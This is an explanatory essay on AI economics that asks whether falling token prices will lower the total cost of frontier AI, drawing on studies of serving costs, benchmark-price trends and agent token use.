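# Will cheaper tokens lower the total cost of frontier AI?

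## What a token costs, and what "total cost" can mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given moment, such as the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code. Customers pay for them by subscription or by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Token prices have fallen steeply in recent years, but the companies that build the models and the data centres behind them have kept spending more.

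Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that by October 2026 Silicon Data's index of what buyers pay per million tokens had fallen 54% since late May, from $2.07 to under a dollar. Meanwhile, the largest American hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, were on track for $800 billion of capital spending that year. Whether the total cost of frontier AI will fall along with token prices depends a good deal on whose total is meant.

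### Tokens and the bill

OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The US Declaration of Independence is 1,695 tokens long.

Input tokens make up the customer's request, and output tokens make up the response. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work done before the answer and add to the token count. Cached tokens are text that the model has already processed in the same job and reuses at a much lower price.

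The bill depends heavily on the kind of token. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its GPT-6 Astra model, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its rates for GPT-6 Sol were a fifth of these. In a programming job, a model might read 100,000 tokens of new material, reread 900,000 tokens of earlier work from the cache and write 20,000 tokens. On Astra this would cost $1.00, $0.90 and $1.00 respectively, or $2.90 in all. Without the cache the job would cost $11. On Sol, with the cache, it would cost $0.58.

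The average price of a token can fall without any change in list prices if buyers switch to cheaper models or run more long jobs in which most of the text comes from the cache. Silicon Data's index falls when buyers switch to cheaper models as well as when providers cut prices.

### Running a model and developing one

Training produces a model. Chips process enormous quantities of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both use compute, the industry's word for calculating capacity, which means time on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the electricity that runs them.

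Training is a fixed cost that stays the same however much customers use the model, while inference is a variable cost that grows with every token. As Vipra and Korinek (2023) explained in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, when the fixed cost is high and the variable cost is low, the average cost per unit of output falls as the developer produces more.

The training cost per token depends heavily on how many tokens a model produces. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives rough figures of $20 million to $100 million for the chip time to train a leading model of that year, and $1 to $2 per million tokens for inference. If training costs $100 million, it adds $10 per million tokens for a model that produces 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime, but only 10 cents for one that produces 1,000 trillion. Inference costs $1 to $2 per million tokens in either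 case.

Development cost includes research, failed experiments and researchers' pay, as well as the chip time for one training run. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) found no conceptually clean way to assign a share of OpenAI's research to a single model, since earlier models and abandoned experiments contribute to later models. It is usually safer to count development cost by year than by model.

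Once a developer has trained a model, the training cost is also sunk, meaning that no later decision can recover it. The remaining cost is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), marginal cost depends on GPU time, memory bandwidth and energy, and it falls as the operator processes more requests together and leaves the chips idle less often. The cost of a training run that is still being planned is not yet sunk, so the developer can decline to pay it and will want some expectation of revenue before going ahead.

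### Cost per token and price per token

The cost per token is what the developer spends on computing to process or produce one token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates it by multiplying the chip time a token takes by the chip's hourly rent. The paper assumes that Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, a chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users makes 3.6 million an hour, at about 56 cents per million. If low demand reduces output to 200 tokens a second, the cost rises to $2.78 per million. Better software lowers the cost by raising the speed, and higher chip rents raise it.

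The price per token is what the customer pays, and it need not follow the cost. In March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its own inference cost at about $87,072 a day and its theoretical daily revenue at $562,027, as Capital Brief reported in *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. DeepSeek called this a margin of 545%, dividing the gain by the cost. Gross margin, the more common measure, divides the gain by revenue and comes to about 85%. Both figures overstate what DeepSeek earned. Its actual revenue was much lower because it charged for only some of its services, while free users' tokens still took up chip time.

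### Five totals

People who disagree about the total cost of AI are often adding up different things. At least five totals are in play.

- The cost of one finished task is what a buyer pays to get one piece of work done, such as a repaired program. It depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) has a simple illustration: if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of that result rises tenfold.
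- A buyer's yearly bill is everything that a firm or a person pays for AI in a year, over all tasks.
- A developer's serving cost is the computing cost of running finished models for all users, whether or not they pay.
- A developer's whole spending adds research, experiments, training, salaries, marketing and administration.
- The industry's spending on chips and data centres is the investment in physical capacity. Builders pay for it ahead of use, on a forecast of demand in later years.

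Adding these together would count some of the same money three times, because the buyer's bill is the developer's revenue, the developer spends part of that revenue renting chips, and the rent repays the company that bought the chips.

They can also move in opposite directions, as in this invented example. One developer sells one model to 1,000 identical firms. Between the first year and the second, the developer's cost per million tokens drops from $6 to $1.50, and its price drops from $10 to $4. The firms begin to use the model for harder work, so the tokens used per task rise from 1 million to 1.5 million. Each firm also increases its tasks from 10,000 to 20,000 a year. The developer raises its development spending from $60 million to $110 million and holds its other costs at $20 million. The cloud companies that supply its chips expect more growth and raise their building budget from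 $300 million to $450 million.

| Total | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one finished task | $10 | $6 |
| One firm's yearly bill | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Developer's serving cost | $60 million | $45 million |
| Developer's whole spending | $140 million | $175 million |
| Industry's spending on chips and data centres | $300 million | $450 million |

An engineer at one of these firms would say that AI had become 40% cheaper, the finance director would say that it had become 20% more expensive, and both would be right.

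The developer's gross margin rises from 40% to 62.5%, yet its yearly loss grows from $40 million to $55 million. Its gross profit of $75 million in the second year is more than the $60 million it spent on development in the first year, but by then it is paying for a more expensive successor. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, explain their companies' losses in much this way, according to Sevilla and colleagues, who doubt that revenue from recent models has covered the cost of developing them.

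### Two identities

Two pieces of arithmetic hold whatever the evidence turns out to be. One is for buyers:

spending = price × quantity

Price here means the average price per token, and quantity means the number of tokens bought. If the price halves, spending rises only if quantity more than doubles, and if the price falls by 80%, quantity must grow more than fivefold. Economists use the term "Jevons effect" for a rise in total consumption of something caused by a fall in the cost of using it, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Spending can rise or fall when consumption rises. In the invented example, the price fell by 60% and the firms used three times as many tokens, so spending rose by 20%. If they had used only twice as many, spending would have fallen by 20%.

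The other identity is for the developer:

developer's cost = cost per token × tokens + development cost + other costs

The first product is the serving cost. Its token count includes free users' tokens, so it is larger than the quantity in the buyers' identity. The remaining terms are hard to separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts company spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but staff spending belongs partly to development and partly to running the business. Sevilla and colleagues, writing for Epoch, had to assume a split, and assigned 40% of OpenAI's stock compensation to running its models. A different assumption would move money between development cost and other costs without changing the total.

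Cheaper tokens directly lower the serving cost, as long as use does not grow faster than the cost per token falls. They are less closely linked to development cost. Faster chips and better software also make each experiment and training run cheaper, but the developer can either keep the saving or spend it on a bigger experiment.

### The argument that the total will not fall

With these terms in hand, the argument takes five steps.

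1. Cost per token keeps falling.
2. Buyers respond by using more tokens and dearer models.
3. Developers put the savings into larger models.
4. They must recover the resulting fixed costs through prices.
5. So the total does not fall.

Different people supply different parts of the argument. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, holds a version of premise 2. In Rogelberg (2026), *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, he predicts that as tokens get cheaper, firms will run more agents (AI systems that carry out long jobs by themselves) and automate more of their work. Analysts at the consultancy Bain add that firms feel compelled to upgrade to each new model instead of keeping the old one and saving money. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argues for premise 4, saying that customers' total spending has to keep rising if the developers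 are to become profitable and repay their investors.

The premises concern different totals. If use grows faster than prices fall, premise 2 is enough to keep a buyer's bill from falling, regardless of what developers spend. Premise 3 is enough to keep a developer's total spending high even while buyers' bills shrink, as long as investors cover the difference. Premise 4 connects the two totals, because under it buyers eventually pay for development.

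It is also the premise that needs the most careful wording. A developer cannot charge more for a token merely because training was expensive, since that money is already spent and a rival with a similar model can undercut it. The premise is more plausible as a claim about future models. If developers expect never to earn back the cost of the next model, they will eventually stop building such models, or investors will stop funding them.

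The opposing view accepts premise 1 but disputes premise 2, holding that most work does not need the best model. As cheap models improve, they can do a growing share of tasks, and a firm with a good enough model has little reason to pay for a better one. In Phillips (2026), *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-spending firm Ramp, says a business can now "get a lot of work done" with a fairly cheap model.

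If several developers offer models of similar quality, or if anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), competition forces each seller to price close to its serving cost or lose customers. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) compares tokens in such a market to salt or wheat. Developers could not then recover ever larger development costs, so they would have to hold those costs down.

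On this view, spending levels off. Suppose the 1,000 firms had kept to their old tasks, which used 1 million tokens each, and each firm had increased its volume only to 15,000 tasks a year. At the new price of $4 per million tokens, each firm's bill would have fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. The developer would have taken in $60 million, less than the $110 million it planned to spend on development.

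Slok and Bain reply that the standard for "good enough" keeps rising, because once a team sees that a model can do harder work, it gives the model harder work. According to Roytburg, Kharazian answers that businesses will pay high prices but judge them against the alternatives on the market, and that the mid-priced models are "also really good".

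## How fast the cost of a given capability is falling, and why

Premise 1 is that the cost per token keeps falling. The price at fixed capability matters more to a buyer. This is the lowest price at which anyone sells access to a model that reaches a given score on a given test. The two usually fall together, though a model that needs fewer tokens can make a job cheaper at the same cost per token. Total cost here means the cost of one finished task of constant quality.

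### One cost per token, worked through

Besides the chip's hourly rent and its throughput (the tokens it produces per second), a full calculation needs the share of time in which the chip is working:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in February 2025. The Decoder reported that its models took in 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens that day, using an average of 226.75 servers. Each server held eight Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, or $16 per server per hour.

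A server generating output produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 53.3 million an hour, so a million output tokens cost 30 cents. A server processing input handled about 73,700 tokens a second, so a million input tokens cost 6 cents. At these rates, the day's tokens cost about $87,100, almost exactly the $87,072 that DeepSeek reported. Input cost so little partly because 56.3% of it came from the cache.

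This calculation counts only the servers in use. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the number of servers peaked at 278. If DeepSeek had paid for all 278 around the clock and kept them busy 82% of the time, a million output tokens would have cost 37 cents. DeepSeek avoided this extra cost by giving spare servers to its researchers at night. A company that had no other use for spare servers and kept its chips busy half the time would pay 60 cents per million output tokens.

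Idle time raises costs for owners as well as renters. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of owning an A800, an older Nvidia chip, at about $0.79 an hour if it runs constantly. At 70% use, each useful hour costs $1.13.

### Getting more tokens from a chip

Most of the savings come from raising throughput. A chip handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole request at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Prefill is usually limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and decode by how fast it reads from memory.

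Batching lets one fetch of a model's parameters from memory serve many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Fetching all the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, a batch of B users takes roughly 868 + 0.5B milliseconds while memory is the limit, and 1.5B milliseconds once arithmetic is.

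A single user would get 1,000 tokens in 0.87 seconds. A hundred users would together get 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, so the rack produces about 95 times as much per second for the same rent. The gains run out near 870 users, after which a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer. These figures assume an ideal machine. Fitting the estimates to 111 real runs of a sister model lowered the rack's estimated throughput by more than a third.

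Batching, or processing several requests at once, lowers the cost of each token but slows the output for each user. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs open-weight models on real hardware and publishes the logs, according to its *About InferenceX*. In one configuration from its *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At $2 an hour per chip, that raises the cost of a million tokens from 9 cents to $2.78. Zhuang and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale when they ran 2,993 medical requests through their own model on two A800 chips. With 8 requests at a time, the job took 2,034 seconds and cost about 89 cents. With 48 at a time, it took 774 seconds and cost 34 cents. Beyond 48, the speed for each user dropped sharply.

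Better chips lower the cost of tokens at any given speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares two chips serving the same model. At 54 tokens a second per user, a million tokens, input and output together, cost $0.59 on the older H100 and $0.082 on the GB200. A GB200 costs its owner $1.86 an hour and an H100 costs $1.17, so the GB200 must produce about 11 times as many tokens an hour. At 100 tokens a second per user, a token costs 20 times as much on the H100 as on the GB200, so the newer chip matters most to customers who want fast answers.

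A model's design matters as much as the chip. Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into many parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* counts as an 18-fold cut in arithmetic. Memory traffic falls by less, because different users' tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chip still fetches nearly all the experts. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need many users at once to be economical.

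Operators can also use lower-precision arithmetic, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 or 16, at some risk to accuracy. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. At 8 bits, they would fill 1,000 gigabytes and take twice as long to fetch from memory.

Speculative decoding eases the same bottleneck. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total throughput rises only 1.6- to 2-fold.

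When a job rereads the same text many times, reusing the cache saves more than any of these. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* calculates that, with the earlier text cached, each new token takes about 12d² + 2nd operations per layer of the network, where n is the length of the text so far and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For the largest models of 2025, that is 1 to 2 trillion operations across all layers, compared with 80 to 400 quadrillion to process a 100,000-token text from scratch. Coding agents gain most because they resend the same growing history at every step. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median request was 140,000 tokens long, and in theory about 99% of a typical request could come from the cache.

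The last method is to replace the model with a smaller one. In distillation, a developer has a large model write out worked answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model has fewer parameters to fetch and multiply, and all the other savings still apply to it.

Multiplying these savings together would overstate the total, because several of them relieve the same bottleneck. Speculative decoding, for example, helps only while memory is the limit, and it makes arithmetic the limit sooner. Closed developers also do not publish how they combine these methods, so outsiders have to measure the overall effect from prices.

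### The price of a fixed score

The most careful measurement is *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of MIT. They used Internet Archive snapshots of the price-tracking site Artificial Analysis to find the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They combined these prices with Epoch AI's records of each model's score and token use on a test. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running the whole test, which accounts for models that have cheap tokens but use many of them.

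They used three tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and its sample has 138 price points from 93 models. OTIS Mock AIME (AIME for short) is competition mathematics. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software, and it has only 21 price points from 19 models. For each test they fitted this equation:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

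The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price at a fixed score. On GPQA-Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

The main results include only models on the Pareto frontier. This excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, on the reasoning that a sensible buyer would not choose it.

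| Test | Yearly fall in price, frontier models (90% interval) | Open-weight frontier models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software result is much weaker than the other two because its interval includes a rising price. It also relies on current cache prices, since the researchers had no historical ones, and cached tokens make up much of the cost of SWE-bench runs. This gap is unfortunate because a lot of AI spending goes to software.

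Without the frontier filter, the yearly fall shrinks to 3.8-fold on GPQA-Diamond, 7.0-fold on AIME and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the makers of the models that the filter excludes had other aims, such as speed. Buyers therefore get the headline rate by switching each time a better deal appears, and may see a much smaller fall if they stay with one supplier.

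The rate also depends on how hard the work is. When the researchers sorted models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score and followed the cheapest in each band, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. The lower figure is a fall of about 41% a year, not much more than cheaper hardware alone would deliver. The researchers think distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Timing may also explain part of the gap. When only one or two models can reach a score, buyers pay launch prices for it, and the steepest cuts come as soon as rivals arrive. On AIME, it took about three months for a model that cost ten cents to run through the test to match one that had cost a dollar.

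### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because engineers find better methods, chips improve or sellers accept thinner margins. Open-weight models provide a control for margins, because competition among hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. When those prices fall, the cause should be better methods or chips.

Among open-weight models, the price of a given level of performance on GPQA-Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.43 to cheaper hardware, based on an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance drops 30% a year. They attribute the remaining factor of 3.2 to algorithmic progress, a term they use for everything except hardware and competition, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

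On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3, the product of 3.2 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and about 1.15 for competition. On AIME, the competition factor is 2.5, nearly as large as the algorithmic one. Thinner margins therefore explain a small share of the fall on GPQA-Diamond and a large share on AIME, and two tests are not enough to say which is typical.

The 3-fold figure holds only for open-weight models on the frontier. Across all 72 open-weight price points for GPQA-Diamond, the price at a given score fell 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone.

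The hardware adjustment is probably too small as well. The 30% estimate tracks raw computing performance per dollar, but the speed of decoding is limited mostly by memory. SemiAnalysis' comparison shows a 7-fold gain between two Nvidia chips announced two years apart, or about 2.7-fold a year, though some of that will be due to software written for the newer chip. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows a similar discrepancy for the industry's whole stock of chips, with capacity to serve AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If hardware has contributed a factor of more than 1.43, algorithms have contributed less than 3. The overall fall in price stays the same, but more of it then depends on companies continuing to buy new chips.

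Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. A standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that this compute fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues for a much faster fall. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least training compute. For 2023 to 2025, the median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so the rate is very uncertain.

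The word "catch-up" in MIRI's title matters for the total cost because a developer that follows the leader can train on the outputs of the leader's large model. The follower's costs don't include the compute used to train that large model, so small models are cheap partly because someone paid to train a large one.

### Why earlier estimates reached 1,000-fold

Estimates in circulation before *The Price of Progress* were much higher. In 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI reported that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Others rounded the top of the range up to 1,000. Cottier's team took six tests, picked a level of performance such as GPT-4's, listed each model that reached it at a new lowest price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price per token. For GPT-4's level on GPQA-Diamond, the price fell from $37.50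 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted line gives a fall of 40-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons, not all equally good, for their lower figures. They priced whole test runs, they began in April 2024 and so missed the technology's earliest days, and they had almost ten times as many models per test.

Pricing whole runs matters a great deal for reasoning models because they write many more tokens, so Cottier's team left those models out. For the models it did include, the team found that run costs had fallen at about the same rate as token prices. The largest gap was 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

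When Cottier's team left out the technology's early days, its median estimate of how fast costs fall rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. If costs had fallen unusually fast in that period, leaving it out should have lowered the estimate.

The estimated rate also depends on how many models it includes. The 900-fold figure comes from four prices over seven months. GPT-4o reached a certain GPQA-Diamond score in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and by December Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, had matched it at $0.12. That is a 62-fold drop. The 900-fold figure assumes that the same pace would have lasted a full year, which it might not have. Without Phi 4, the cheapest match by February 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, which gives a rate of about 160-fold a year, measured from the first price to the last.

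The pace in 2024 also seems to have been exceptional. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a break in the price series to May 2024, when GPT-4o offered GPT-4's level of performance at $5 per million input tokens instead of $30 and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. The paper's index of productivity rose about 4-fold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year. The data from Cottier's team end in early 2025, just after the price war, while the MIT data run nine months further, so the team's estimate of how fast prices fall is likely to be higher.

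### Measurements from 2026

Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate towards the MIT figure. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), its reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI adds in a footnote that the earlier price series is not ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is unusually exposed to models trained to do well on the tests.

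The essay's worked example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or roughly 5-fold a year. The whole saving came from using fewer tokens, so an index of token prices would have missed it or even shown a rise.

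List prices have fallen the slowest. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tracks them to March 2026 and finds that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, while the flagship class shows no clear trend. Even for the two cheaper classes the fits are weak, with time explaining 19% and 31% of the variation, respectively. This is consistent with the MIT study because a middle-class model from 2026 is far better than one from 2023, so the price of a class can fall slowly while the price of a given score falls fast.

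The price of tokens from a given large model might even rise. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in May 2026 that global capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold. They expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Silicon Data's index has fallen since then, which fits the expected move to smaller models. But the index mixes large and small models, so its fall is little evidence of whether tokens from the largest ones have become more expensive.

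### Prices, test scores and yesterday's capability

All of these studies measure prices, but premise 1 is about costs, and prices can fall more slowly or more quickly than costs. Sellers of closed models rarely reprice them (Gundlach and colleagues found a single case), so when serving gets cheaper, the developer keeps the saving until a rival or successor appears. The price can then fall a long way with no change in cost. DeepSeek's R1 entered the market in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* treats the gap as proof that o1's price reflected market power, although R1 may also have been cheaper to run. By September 2026, Ara Kharazian of Ramp was attributing part of the latest fall to competition forcing the labs to cut prices (Fortune, 2026).

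The fall can last longer if it comes from better methods than from shrinking margins, because margins can shrink only to zero, while methods can improve for as long as engineers find better ones. The open-weight figures are the best way to tell the two causes apart, and they still show a 4.6-fold yearly fall on both tests that have them. A cautious reader who distrusts the other figures could use that rate, at least for frontier models.

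The test scores in these studies are less reliable than the prices. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a test, or on the test itself by accident, and Cottier's team thought that this had become more common since 2024. Small distilled models gain most from this. Epoch AI's essay describes them as more brittle than their scores suggest, and they also set the lowest prices in these series. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest entry in nine of the series that Cottier's team published. If a cheap model equals GPT-4o on a science quiz but does worse at an actual job, the price of doing that job has fallen by less than the data imply, though none of the studies measures how much less.

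The same essay suggests that models may also need a minimum number of parameters to do long, varied work, however well developers train them. The 1.7-fold rate in the lowest score band could be an early sign of this limit, since the models there were already small.

Falling prices at a fixed capability also apply only to tasks that some model can already do. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI first becomes able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline, the job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. A firm that can wait two years would save 99%, but one that wants the best model available pays something like the launch price each year. On the MIT team's tests, the cost of running the record-setting models rose over the same months in which the cost of reaching every fixed score fell.

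## Why the best models can cost more to use

Premise 2 is that buyers respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them and moving to more expensive models. For buyers who switch models, total cost still means the cost of one finished task, but they now use the best model available, so the quality of the work also rises over time.

### Cost per task

A task costs the buyer the sum of three products:

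cost per task = fresh input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI calculates its customers' token charges with this formula. Reasoning tokens count as output, although the customer usually does not see them.

In a hypothetical job, an agent works on a large program for several hours. It reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 50 million from the cache and writes 0.3 million. Those tokens would cost very different amounts on five models released in 2026.

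| Model | Price per million tokens (fresh input / output / cached) | Fresh input | Output | Cached input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 | $15 | $50 | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $10 | $15 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $8 | $12 | $10 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $4 | $6 | $10 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $2 | $3 | $5 | $10 |

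The Fable models are Anthropic's flagships, and Opus is its next tier down. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the first two sets of prices, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the third. The prices of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol come from a timeline of price cuts in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). Anthropic also charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes on Fable 5 and 5.1. If the agent stored all its fresh input this way, the bill for each of those models would be $2.50 higher.

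Cached text is 97% of the tokens in this job, which is typical of coding agents, but only two-thirds of the Fable 5 bill. Anthropic's 75% cut in the cached price therefore halves the bill. Woolf concludes that the cut made Fable 5.1 70% to 75% cheaper to use, but this applies the cut to cached text's usual share of the tokens (96% to 99%) instead of its share of the bill. The saving was smaller on a broader mix of tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cut lowered the average cost of a task from about $5.16 to $3.76, or 27%.

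The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is seldom true. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 in the same tests, despite the cheaper cache, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

### Why tasks take more tokens

Most reasoning models let the buyer set how much effort goes into reasoning before the answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.1 produced 13.1 million output tokens at its lowest effort setting and 143.7 million at its highest. Its score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, rose from 58 to 66.

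The last few points of a model's score are usually the most expensive. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33 at $0.26 per task on low effort, 44 at $1.18 on the second-highest setting and 47 at $1.99 on the highest. The final three points raised the cost per task by 69%.

Agents add a second source of growth. In each turn, an agent runs a program or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. If something fails, it takes more turns to try again. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 averaged 76 to 103 turns per task at its three highest effort settings, compared with 55 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

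A job's cost grows faster than its length because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model has reread 2.45 million tokens in total after 50 turns and 9.9 million after 100, about four times as many. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one run of the whole index, or about 100 tokens read for each one written. Caching makes each reread token cheap, but at these volumes rereading can still be a third or more of the bill.

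A model with a higher token price does not necessarily cost more per task, because a better model may need fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers should therefore look at cost per task, and gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, whose tokens cost about five times as much as those of Opus but which can solve the same problem with fewer of them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that it used about 40% fewer tokens than its predecessor but cost about 20% more to test, which implies that the price per token had roughly doubled.

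GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, is another example. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its cost per task on the Intelligence Index was only about 60% higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On a separate coding index, its cost per task was about 15% higher because it used a third as many tokens.

### The rise in the cost of record scores

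In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each of three tests on whichever model held the record at the time. This cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching any given score fell 5- to 10-fold. Over that period, the extra tokens and larger models raised the cost more than cheaper tokens lowered it.

Both trends can be true because the record-setting models did far more computing per question. An extreme case is OpenAI's o3, which at high effort cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

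The range is wide partly because few models set records. Seven did on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, and five did on each of the other two tests. The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. The rise was also much weaker outside the frontier. The average cost of running a model through SWE-bench Verified, the software test, stayed roughly constant, although a few models cost thousands of dollars to run.

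Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the improvement in scores went along with higher spending. They fitted two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = α + β₁ × time + error

logit(score) = α + β₂ × time + β₃ × log(price of running the test) + error

The regressions are nested because setting β₃ to zero in the second gives the first. β₁ is the yearly improvement when buyers may pay any price, and β₂ is the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to run. β₂ would be close to zero if newer models scored higher only because they cost more, and it would equal β₁ if price explained none of the improvement.

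The main GPQA-Diamond sample has 53 price points for models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. In this sample, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year (β₁), or by 0.68 a year with spending held constant (β₂), so 48% of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. At these rates, a trend that starts at a score of 50% would reach about 79% a year later if buyers paid whatever the best models cost, and about 66% if they held their spending constant.

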